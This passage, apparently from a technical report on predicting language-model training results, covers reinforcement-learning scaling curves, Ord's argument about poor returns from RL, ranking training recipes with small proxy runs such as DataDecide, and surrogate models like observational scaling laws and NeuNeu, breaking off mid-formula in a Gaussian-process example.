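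This test was easier than the length of the run suggests. Compute only doubled between the end of the fit and the end of the run, compared with a 333-fold increase for the Delphi ladder. According to the fitted constants, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. That would raise the success rate by at most 0.03, not much more than the variation between identical runs. A second test, on the larger mixture-of-experts model Llama 4 Scout, had the same limitation. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the run up to 45,000, a period in which the model went from 90% to 98% of its total gain. The tests show that a stable run levels off where the curve predicts, but they provide little evidence about forecasts made near the midpoint, when stopping the run would still avoid most of its cost.

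### What changes the ceiling and what changes the speed

The fitted constants let a developer separate recipes that learn quickly from recipes that end up better. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied its scale:

| Run | Ceiling | Steepness | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
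| Same, with generations of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Same, with a batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| ScaleRL, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer generations and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed the run. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the run with short generations had made 70% of its gain and the one with long generations only 12%. A developer comparing the runs then would have chosen short generations, which had the lower ceiling.

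In the early experiments, numerical precision and the training objective (the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes) also changed the ceiling. Calculating the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, such as how to average over attempts, how to rescale rewards and whether to penalize long answers, mostly affected speed. Letting some chips generate attempts continuously while others train, instead of alternating between the two, also mostly increased speed. Because the curve measures compute in GPU-hours, part of that increase comes from chips sitting idle less often, and the model may not learn any more per FLOP.

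Whether a choice lowers the ceiling or mainly affects the speed of reaching it depends on the rest of the recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' early experiments, an older objective lowered the ceiling. When they later took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, all the ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of one another, and going back to the older objective mainly reduced the steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77.

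### Predictions across model sizes and tasks

Extending a curve forward predicts only the run it came from. The 8-billion-parameter model's curve did not indicate that Scout would have a ceiling of 0.71 or overtake the smaller model using a sixth of the compute. Khatri and colleagues left laws that cover different model sizes to future work.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted such a law to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the share of unsolved problems falls as a power law in compute:

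log(1 − R) = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N<sub>0</sub>/N).

N is the number of parameters, and k(N) measures how quickly a model of that size improves. k(N) rises with N towards a limit K. Using only data from models with up to 32 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues closely predicted k for the 72-billion-parameter model. Their constants for base models imply that ten times as much compute reduces the share of unsolved problems by about 10% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 20% for one with 32 billion and 25% for one with 72 billion. The reduction would not exceed 30%, however large the model.

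All their fits have an R² above 0.99, but the law's use for forecasting is limited. It has no formula for E(N), which sets the level of each model's line, so results from small models can be used to predict how fast the large one improves but not the score it reaches. A more detailed formula in the same paper also needs two constants fitted to the 72-billion-parameter model itself. The power law has no ceiling, so it can hold only until a run starts to level off. The forecasts also apply only to mathematics. Training barely improved the models' results on code and science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

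A law that starts from pretraining can predict the level too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. Most of their runs were too short to determine the ceiling of an S-shaped curve, so they used a straight line that approximates its middle part:

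R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log<sub>10</sub> C − 20).

L is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is the reinforcement-learning compute in FLOP. The function f gives the success rate at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which is higher for models with a lower loss. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and it grows mainly with the amount of pretraining data. An ordinary pretraining ladder can predict L, so the law can estimate the success rate for an untried combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

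When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, the typical error was 0.019, or about 2 percentage points. It fell to 0.010 when they used the measured loss instead of a predicted one. When they left out all the runs of one model size, the error was between 0.013 and 0.017 for the three smaller sizes and 0.048 for the largest. Only the test on the largest size resembles forecasting a bigger model, and that model was just 3.4 times as large as the next one, so errors could be much greater over the larger jumps in scale that matter to developers. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics problems, but they tested only that one size.

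Cheng and colleagues predict the best number of attempts per problem rather than a score. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments with three base models, this number rose with compute and then levelled off. On one set of easy problems it levelled off at 512, and 2,048 attempts brought no further benefit. This maximum depends on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty, so a developer has to measure it again for each new combination.

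Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games. The average game score didn't extrapolate well because points don't rise evenly with learning, so they compared agents on the same game levels, counted the higher score as a win and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute, and this trend held up to 100 times the compute of the smaller runs. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that much of a lead wins about 80% of comparisons. The ratings don't measure how much of the game an agent can complete, however. In one game, the best model size shrank over part of the range as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

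### Ord's argument about poor returns

A run may not be worth its cost even if developers can predict its results. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning improves models much less per unit of compute than other uses do. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, of scores on the mathematics competition AIME. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute to think raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing the compute for reinforcement learning 100 times raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart that included o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grew by about that factor.

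By earlier estimates, a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, about one GPT generation, improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in thinking. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking for the same gain, Ord calculates that its compute would have to grow a million-fold to match one generation.

Developers could ignore such poor returns while reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute. If it grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as an xAI chart suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expects most further gains to come from longer thinking, which developers have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

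One commenter on *How well does RL scale* (Ord, 2025) objected that scores level off as a model thinks for longer, and that reinforcement learning raises the level they reach. An older model might therefore never match a newer one, however long it thinks. Ord accepts that training makes longer thinking useful, but replies that users still have to pay for it. The commenter expects them to pay if models can complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubts that consumers who pay about a dollar a day would accept a bill 1,000 times as high.

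Another commenter pointed out a gap in Ord's explanation, which linked the shallow slope to how little a model learns from each attempt, often just whether the final answer was right. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its line on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. The slope is shallower only if learning becomes less efficient as training continues.

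Growing answer length could cause that. Ord cites a chart in which the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. This would halve the slope. The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. If the guess is right, matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute, instead of a million times as much.

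The million-fold figure is the weakest part of Ord's argument, because it multiplies two rough conversions, one of which relies on a single benchmark and on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Khatri and colleagues also found that returns depend on the recipe. But for a fixed model and recipe, their curve eventually flattens, so returns end up even lower than on Ord's straight line. Ord's point about costs doesn't depend on either conversion and is much harder to dispute. Ord also assumed that growth in pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's loss figures show its base models improving quickly in 2026.

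### Two kinds of training in one compute total

A model's training compute includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so two models with the same total can have very different abilities. Moving half of Chinchilla's compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning would raise its pretraining loss by only about 0.02 nats, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, but could greatly improve its success rate on mathematics problems. Forecasts of loss should therefore use only pretraining compute, while forecasts of task scores should use both amounts as separate inputs.

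The mix of training types also distorts growth rates. Expanding reinforcement learning barely changes total training compute until its share is large. The trend could therefore bend simply because reinforcement learning has reached a large share, even if developers are expanding each kind of training as fast as before.

Researchers count the compute for reinforcement learning in different ways. Tan and colleagues count 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which leaves out the compute for generating the attempts. Shen and colleagues count 10, because they include generation and a second model that keeps the trained one from drifting too far. Their method would give a compute figure 1.7 times as large for the same run. Khatri and colleagues use GPU-hours, and put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining compute.

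The best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning probably changes with the budget, so analysts can't correct for the mix by assuming a constant share. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share rose from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. One of Ord's commenters expects reinforcement learning to take most of the compute eventually, because it can teach skills that ordinary text doesn't contain and text for pretraining is running out.

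## Choosing between training recipes from small runs

A developer choosing between two recipes needs to predict only which will produce the better large model, not how good that model will be. This is easier in that an error that shifts both forecasts equally leaves their order unchanged. But serious candidates often differ very little, which makes them hard to rank. A 1% error in a forecast of loss can hide a 0.5% difference between two recipes.

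The simplest method is to train one small model with each recipe and choose the recipe whose model performs best. Researchers call these small training runs proxy runs. The method works if the recipes rank in the same order when used to train larger models.

### Where two loss curves cross

Suppose recipes A and B have the same irreducible loss, and the rest of the loss is 2.00 × C<sup>−0.05</sup> for A and 2.20 × C<sup>−0.06</sup> for B, where C is compute in units of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. B has a higher loss than A at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, but its loss falls faster as compute increases.

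| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, A | Reducible loss, B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.00 | 2.20 | A |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.59 | 1.67 | A |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.262 | 1.266 | A |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.00 | 0.96 | B |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.80 | 0.73 | B |

The curves cross where C<sup>0.01</sup> = 2.20/2.00 = 1.1, so C is 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 13,800, which is 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. All proxy runs smaller than that favour A, which is the right choice for a target run of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP but the wrong one for a target of 10<sup>24</sup>.

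A developer could fit a curve to runs of several sizes for each recipe and calculate where the curves cross, but the result is extremely sensitive to the exponents. If the exponents differed by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the curves would cross at 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and if they differed by 0.005, at 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer may therefore be able to tell from a ladder that two recipes are converging, but not whether they will cross before the target.

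### DataDecide

To find out how often the ranking from small runs holds for large ones, someone has to train large models with the losing recipes too, which developers rarely do. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for pretraining data in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. The datasets included well-known web collections and variants with different mixtures, filters and rules for removing duplicates. Each combination had three random seeds, although the second and third runs ended early at the smaller sizes. The training took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

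The true order of the 25 datasets is their ranking by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, over all three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of datasets that the small models put in that same order. Guessing would get 50%. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models got about 80%, which leaves around 60 pairs in the wrong order. Each of those small runs used about 2% of the compute of a large one.

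Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, most of them versions of Bhagia and colleagues' two-step forecast. None gave better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. Unlike single-size ranking, extrapolation can predict that two datasets will change places at a larger size. But every fitted curve adds error, and a developer could instead spend the compute for the additional sizes on a larger proxy run. The high accuracy of single-size ranking suggests that few datasets really changed places over this range. The measured curves often crossed, but noise can make curves appear to cross. More recent methods may do better. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which models the results on individual questions, reports more robust fits on the same models, especially for low-quality tests.

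How well small models predicted the order of the recipes depended heavily on the test. On ARC-Easy, they could do so with 100,000 times less compute than the target, while on BoolQ the only predictions much better than chance came from partly trained copies of the target models. The measure also mattered. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, 0.01% of the target's compute was enough for a decision accuracy above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests. Ranking the small models by their accuracy had been almost useless on the coding tests. For models closer to the target's size, however, accuracy became the better measure.

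*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. It scored small models by how often each token of a worked solution was among the model's five most probable guesses, with more weight on common tokens. Ranking by test accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. But this measure was the best of 80 that the researchers tried on these datasets, so a developer who had to pick one in advance would probably do worse.

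### What a target of 1 billion parameters leaves untested

The largest DataDecide runs took about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Grok 4 took roughly 700,000 times as much, by Epoch AI's estimate. In the example above, A and B would have kept their order throughout DataDecide's compute range and switched at higher compute. An 80% success rate over a 50-fold increase in compute is therefore weak evidence of the success rate over an increase of several thousand times.

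Data supply could also change the ranking at larger scales. A filter that keeps only the best few percent of documents may leave enough text for a run of 100 billion tokens but not for the tens of trillions that a large run needs. The developer would then have to repeat text or loosen the filter, so the large run would not use the same dataset that did best in the small comparison.

DataDecide used only multiple-choice questions because models with 1 billion parameters can't do much difficult reasoning. No comparable set of models exists for choosing pretraining data by its effect on reasoning. DataDecide also used a single ratio of tokens to parameters. It is good evidence that small runs provide useful information about data, but the 80% figure may not apply to the choices leading developers face.

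### Noise between seeds and spread between recipes

Magnusson and colleagues found that, for models with 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of test scores between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets. Suppose one dataset is truly 1 point better than another and the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the better dataset scores higher only 76% of the time. Averaging three seeds for each dataset raises this to 89%. If the true difference were 3 points, the better dataset would score higher in 98% of single-run comparisons.

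Decisions therefore depend on how large the differences between recipes are relative to the noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured both for a range of tests. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's average score. If models score between 30% and 36% and a typical score fluctuates by 1 point, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6. The paper used checkpoints because training a model several times with different seeds is expensive. In 20 additional runs with different initial parameters or data orders, the noise between checkpoints closely tracked the noise between runs.

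The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted which tests gave good decisions. Developers can use this ratio to choose tests before comparing recipes. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full set of 57, so a longer test isn't always better.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints reduces noise and takes little extra compute. For the average score over 30 tests, it raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when models with 60 million parameters were used to predict the ranking of recipes at 1 billion. Scoring models by their loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, instead of by their accuracy helped more. With 150-million-parameter models, this raised decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7% for the 30-test average and from 51% to 90%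 for a set of competition mathematics problems.

The gain in mathematics is less useful than it looks, because Heineman and colleagues changed the measure for the large models as well as the small ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' answer probabilities hardly helped to predict which data would raise the large model's mathematics score. Decision accuracy rose above 80% only when they ranked the large models by answer probability too. The small runs could therefore predict which data would make correct solutions more probable, but not which would help the large model solve more problems.

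The spread also depends on which datasets are compared. DataDecide's 25 datasets range from an old web collection to some of the best filtered ones available. A developer deciding between two versions of an already good dataset should expect a lower decision accuracy, although picking the worse version would also hurt performance less.

### The settings of proxy runs

Researchers usually train all proxy runs with identical settings, so that only the data differs. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this can favour the wrong dataset. The best settings depend on the data, and developers will tune them to the chosen dataset before a large run, so each dataset should be compared at its own best settings. In one experiment, a web dataset called DCLM beat a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one learning rate but lost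 to it at a slightly higher one. Both rates were ordinary choices for the 125-million-parameter model, and the ranking reversed on both loss and test scores.

A single training step shows how this can happen. With a learning rate η, the step lowers the test loss by approximately

aη − cη²,

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the test text and c measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose a is 10 and c is 1,000 for dataset A, while a is 9 and c is 400 for dataset B. At a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.0090 and B by 0.0086. At 0.002, A lowers it by 0.0160 and B by 0.0164, so the order reverses.

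Tuning every proxy run separately would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues propose instead using a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. The second term then almost disappears and the order depends on a alone. However, the formula doesn't show that this order is right. In the example, A ranks first at a tiny learning rate, but B would lower the loss by 0.051 and A by only 0.025 if each dataset were used with its best rate.

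The case for the method therefore rests on other evidence. Wang and colleagues proved that small learning rates preserve the order of datasets for random-feature models, a kind of network simple enough to analyse mathematically. They also compared 23 datasets in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the large models separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three types of small model with rates below 10<sup>−4</sup>.

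This is a large improvement, but the test may have favored the method. At a tiny learning rate, the result mostly reflects how similar the training data is to the test text, and the main test text and ten of the 23 datasets came from the same collection, the Pile. The method also improved predictions for most of the question-answering tests, so similarity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. As in DataDecide, the target models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the runs used each text only once.

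Wang and colleagues' criticism also applies to DataDecide, which set the learning rate and batch size by a rule based on model size and used the same values for every dataset. Its 80% figure measures how well small runs predict large ones configured by the same rule. The figure could be higher or lower if the large models' settings were tuned for each dataset.

### Gains that change with scale

Developers often describe an improvement by its compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. The multiplier is the same at every scale only if the two loss curves have the same slope. In the earlier example, switching from A to B has a multiplier of 0.15 at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, 1 at the crossing point and 5.9 at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer who measured the multiplier only on small runs would reject B, even though it saves most of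 the compute at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fit the ratio of two losses directly:

G = γ × C<sup>Δβ</sup>,

where γ is the initial ratio and Δβ shows whether the gap is widening or narrowing. For B relative to A, γ is 1.1 and Δβ is −0.01. Held and colleagues interpret Δβ only when its sign is statistically significant, a sensible rule given how much the crossing point depends on it. The formula has no irreducible loss, so it can fail when losses get close to their floor.

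One study trained 255 models with compute budgets of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and mainly compared how the same models did on different kinds of text. With one training dataset, the loss on humanities questions was 21% higher than on science and mathematics questions at the smallest budget but only 4% higher at the largest. A developer who saw only the small models might add humanities text to reduce a gap that shrinks with more compute anyway. Some gaps between national varieties of English widened as compute increased. In some pairs of varieties, the one with the lower loss changed, at around 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in one case and 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in another.

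Held and colleagues also compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Muon, a recent optimizer, clearly outperformed the standard AdamW in small models, but its advantage shrank as the models grew, while modifications intended to make training more stable became more useful. Tests on only the smallest models would therefore not have shown how much each change helps larger ones.

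Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most past efficiency gains depended on scale. An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model, they could account for less than a factor of 10. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale.

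Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gave a multiplier of 352 for the switch to transformers. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' recommended balance of parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' added a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the estimated 3,360-fold total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, proxy runs can miss the changes that produce the largest gains.

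The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have taken about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the curves extend over five orders of magnitude beyond that. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. They also acknowledge that better settings might improve how LSTMs scale, which few researchers have studied.

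Critics have objected that the experiments cover only a handful of improvements, while developers have introduced dozens. Many of those came after 2023, outside the period that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. A more serious problem is that they ran no experiments on datasets and left data out of their total. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared switching from GPT-2's architecture to OLMo 2's with switching from 2019's web text to the best open datasets of 2025. On a naive reading, most of the progress came from data, but they warn against that reading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats better data and a few scale-dependent changes as two possible explanations, both mostly missing from earlier estimates.

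If gains from data are about the same at every scale, small runs remain useful for comparing datasets, even though they can mislead when comparing architectures. DataDecide's results suggest this is the case over the limited range it tested. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for individual changes predicts a 21.7-fold combined gain, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. A developer who tests changes to data or architecture one at a time should therefore also test the final combination.

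### Whether the order survives fine-tuning

Users rarely get a base model, so the developer wants the recipe that produces the best model after further training. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether measurements on base models predict which one will be best after fine-tuning. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining with different data mixtures, filters and training objectives. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and, across all 1,225 pairs of variants, checked how often each measurement correctly predicted the better model.

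| Indicator | Common-sense questions | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score with examples and documents in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Trained classifier using five indicators | 75% | 73% | 75% |

The classifier was tested on variants held out of its training. Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing, and choosing the model with the higher perplexity would have been right 62% to 67% of the time. This is probably because some variants had learned to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token, which made them worse at next-token prediction but often better after fine-tuning. The result is strong evidence against using perplexity to compare models with different training objectives, but weaker evidence against using it to compare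 models that differ only in their data.

Even the classifier got about a quarter of the pairs wrong, and it had trouble mainly with pairs that performed similarly. All 50 variants were the same size, so the experiment doesn't include the additional errors from using a small model to predict a large one. If small runs ordered the large base models correctly 80% of the time, and those base models predicted the order after fine-tuning 75% of the time, the final order would be right in 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of pairs. The second term counts pairs in which the two errors cancel. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the errors are independent and takes the two percentages from different experiments.

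Rankings of fine-tuning data recipes can also change with model size. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) selected recipes using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested seven of them on a model with 7 billion. The same five recipes ranked highest at both sizes, but three of the ten pairs among them changed order. One recipe scored 5.9 points below the best on the small model but only 0.2 points below the best on the large one.

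## Surrogate models that stand in for training runs

A surrogate model is a statistical model, fitted to past training runs, that predicts the result of a run without doing it. Its input is the run's configuration, such as its model size, number of tokens, learning rate and data mixture. Some surrogates also take the first part of the run's training curve. The output is a predicted loss or test score, ideally with an uncertainty range.

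A surrogate predicts a result in seconds, so a developer can compare thousands of configurations, but its predictions depend entirely on past runs and on the assumptions built into it. A proxy run is real training, so it takes hours or days but can produce a result unlike anything in earlier runs.

The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is a very simple surrogate. It predicts loss from only the number of parameters and training tokens, so it gives the same prediction whether the learning rate is set well or badly. More flexible surrogates use more of the configuration or don't assume a fixed formula. They need many more past runs, which can come from other developers' published models or from the developer's own experiments.

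### Ability factors in public models

Training compute is a poor predictor of test scores across model families, because some developers train much better models than others with the same compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore measured ability directly. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that differ most between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming.

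The surrogate has two parts:

S = θ × log C + ν,

score = σ(β·S + α),

where S is the list of a model's three factor values, C is training compute and σ is the standard sigmoid. The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all of them. One family may therefore need ten times as much compute as another to reach the same S, but the surrogate predicts the same score for both once they reach it.

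Ruan and colleagues fitted the second part to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the compute of Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of 30 larger models on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. The scores followed smooth sigmoids, and the errors were much smaller than when compute was the only input. For two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the limit to a quarter of that compute because many of the smaller models were already close to perfect.

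They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models. The predictions remained accurate even for Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 450 times as much compute to train as the largest model in the fit. In another test, they used weaker models' results to accurately predict GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, which require a model to act over many steps. That test was small, since the only models held out were GPT-4 and, for one collection, Claude 2.

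All these predictions used the large model's own scores on the standard tests, so the model already had to exist. For an untrained model, a developer would first have to predict S from compute. That requires θ and ν for the model's family, and therefore several smaller models trained with the same recipe. The method is more useful to someone who wants to know how a new test or prompting technique will work on stronger models. Evaluating 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as evaluating all 47.

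### The score attainable with a given amount of compute

A developer with a fixed budget may want to know what score is realistic after good post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing model evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. For each amount of pretraining compute, they looked for the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed, rather than the best score, which may come from an outlier.

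The curve is a sigmoid in log compute, fitted with a lopsided penalty. Each point by which a model's score lies above the curve adds 0.98 to the penalty, and each point below adds 0.02, so the best fit leaves about 2% of the models above the curve. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

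To test whether the curve stays valid, Zhang, Jin and colleagues sorted models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. In four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Within 2 points is a loose standard, because the share can't be more than 2 points too high, and a share of 96% means that twice as many models exceed the curve as intended. The average error over all six tests was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute.

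Mathematics scores rose faster than the curve predicted. In a separate fit based on parameters and release date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% among the earliest models to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the rise probably comes from training models of the same size on more tokens. Even so, the 54% figure for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is probably too low for a new model, because it pools models of different ages.

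Each check was also limited to the range of compute that the two periods had in common, so it tested the curve on later models of familiar size but not on larger ones. The same limit applies to the version of the paper's method that evaluates only a well-chosen subset of the models. That version used about 20% of the evaluation budget and gave nearly the same curves as the full sample.

### Forecasts from the first part of a run

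*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* predicts a model's test score at a later point in a training run from data collected earlier in the same run. Its surrogate, NeuNeu, is a neural network with 19.5 million parameters. It takes in the target model's test scores so far, the amounts of compute between them, and the probabilities the target model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 of the runs that Magnusson and colleagues had published for DataDecide, covering 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

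For each test run, NeuNeu received the first 20% of the score history and predicted the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that converts loss into accuracy, but the gap varied widely between tasks. On HellaSwag, NeuNeu's error was 0.5 points and the logistic curve's was 4.0. On BoolQ, their errors were 5.3 and 6.5 points, and predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of 7.0.

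The comparison gave each method a different advantage. The logistic curve was given the true future loss, which a forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu was given early scores from the run being predicted, while the logistic curve relied on other runs. Those scores matter a great deal, since a version of NeuNeu without token probability information still achieved about 90% of the improvement. But early scores alone were not enough. An existing general-purpose model for extending learning curves had the same 20% and did only about as well as the logistic curve. NeuNeu's training on the histories of real language models seems to explain why it did better.

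NeuNeu also did well on tasks and models unlike those in its training data. On 13 tasks left out of its training, its errors were lower than those of logistic curves fitted to those tasks. It outperformed the other methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model that isn't a pure transformer. The logistic curve's errors on these models were about four times as high as on new runs of familiar recipes.

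Developers can use such forecasts to decide whether to continue a run. Given the first 20% of two runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would finish with the better score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. For small runs, stopping the one with the worse forecast at that point saves most of its cost. The cost trend implies a $2.9 billion run at the end of 2026. The first 20% of that run would cost about $580 million, so the forecast would come too late to help developers decide whether to start it.

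### Choosing the next trial with a Gaussian process

Developers also use surrogates to choose their next small experiment. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted result and a standard deviation for every configuration. It assumes that similar configurations have similar results. In a common version, the correlation between the results of two configurations is

e<sup>−d²/(2ℓ²)</sup>,

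where d is the distance between them and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly results can change. At a distance of one length scale the correlation is 0.61, and at three it is 0.01. The prediction for an untried configuration combines a starting assumption with the observed results, and nearby trials have the most influence.

Suppose a developer has tried three shares of code in the training data. With 10% code the loss was 3.10, with 30% it was 3.04 and with 50% it was 3.00. Before the trials, the developer assumed a loss of 3.10 for any share, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a length scale of 20 percentage points. If the measurements contain no noise, the Gaussian process gives these predictions for three other shares:

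| Share of code | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.010 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 70% | 3.042 | 0.072 | 0.012 |
| 100% | 3.096 | 0.100 | 0.009 |

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. With y* as the best loss so far, μ as the predicted loss and s as its standard deviation, it is

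(y* − μ) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (y* − μ)/s,

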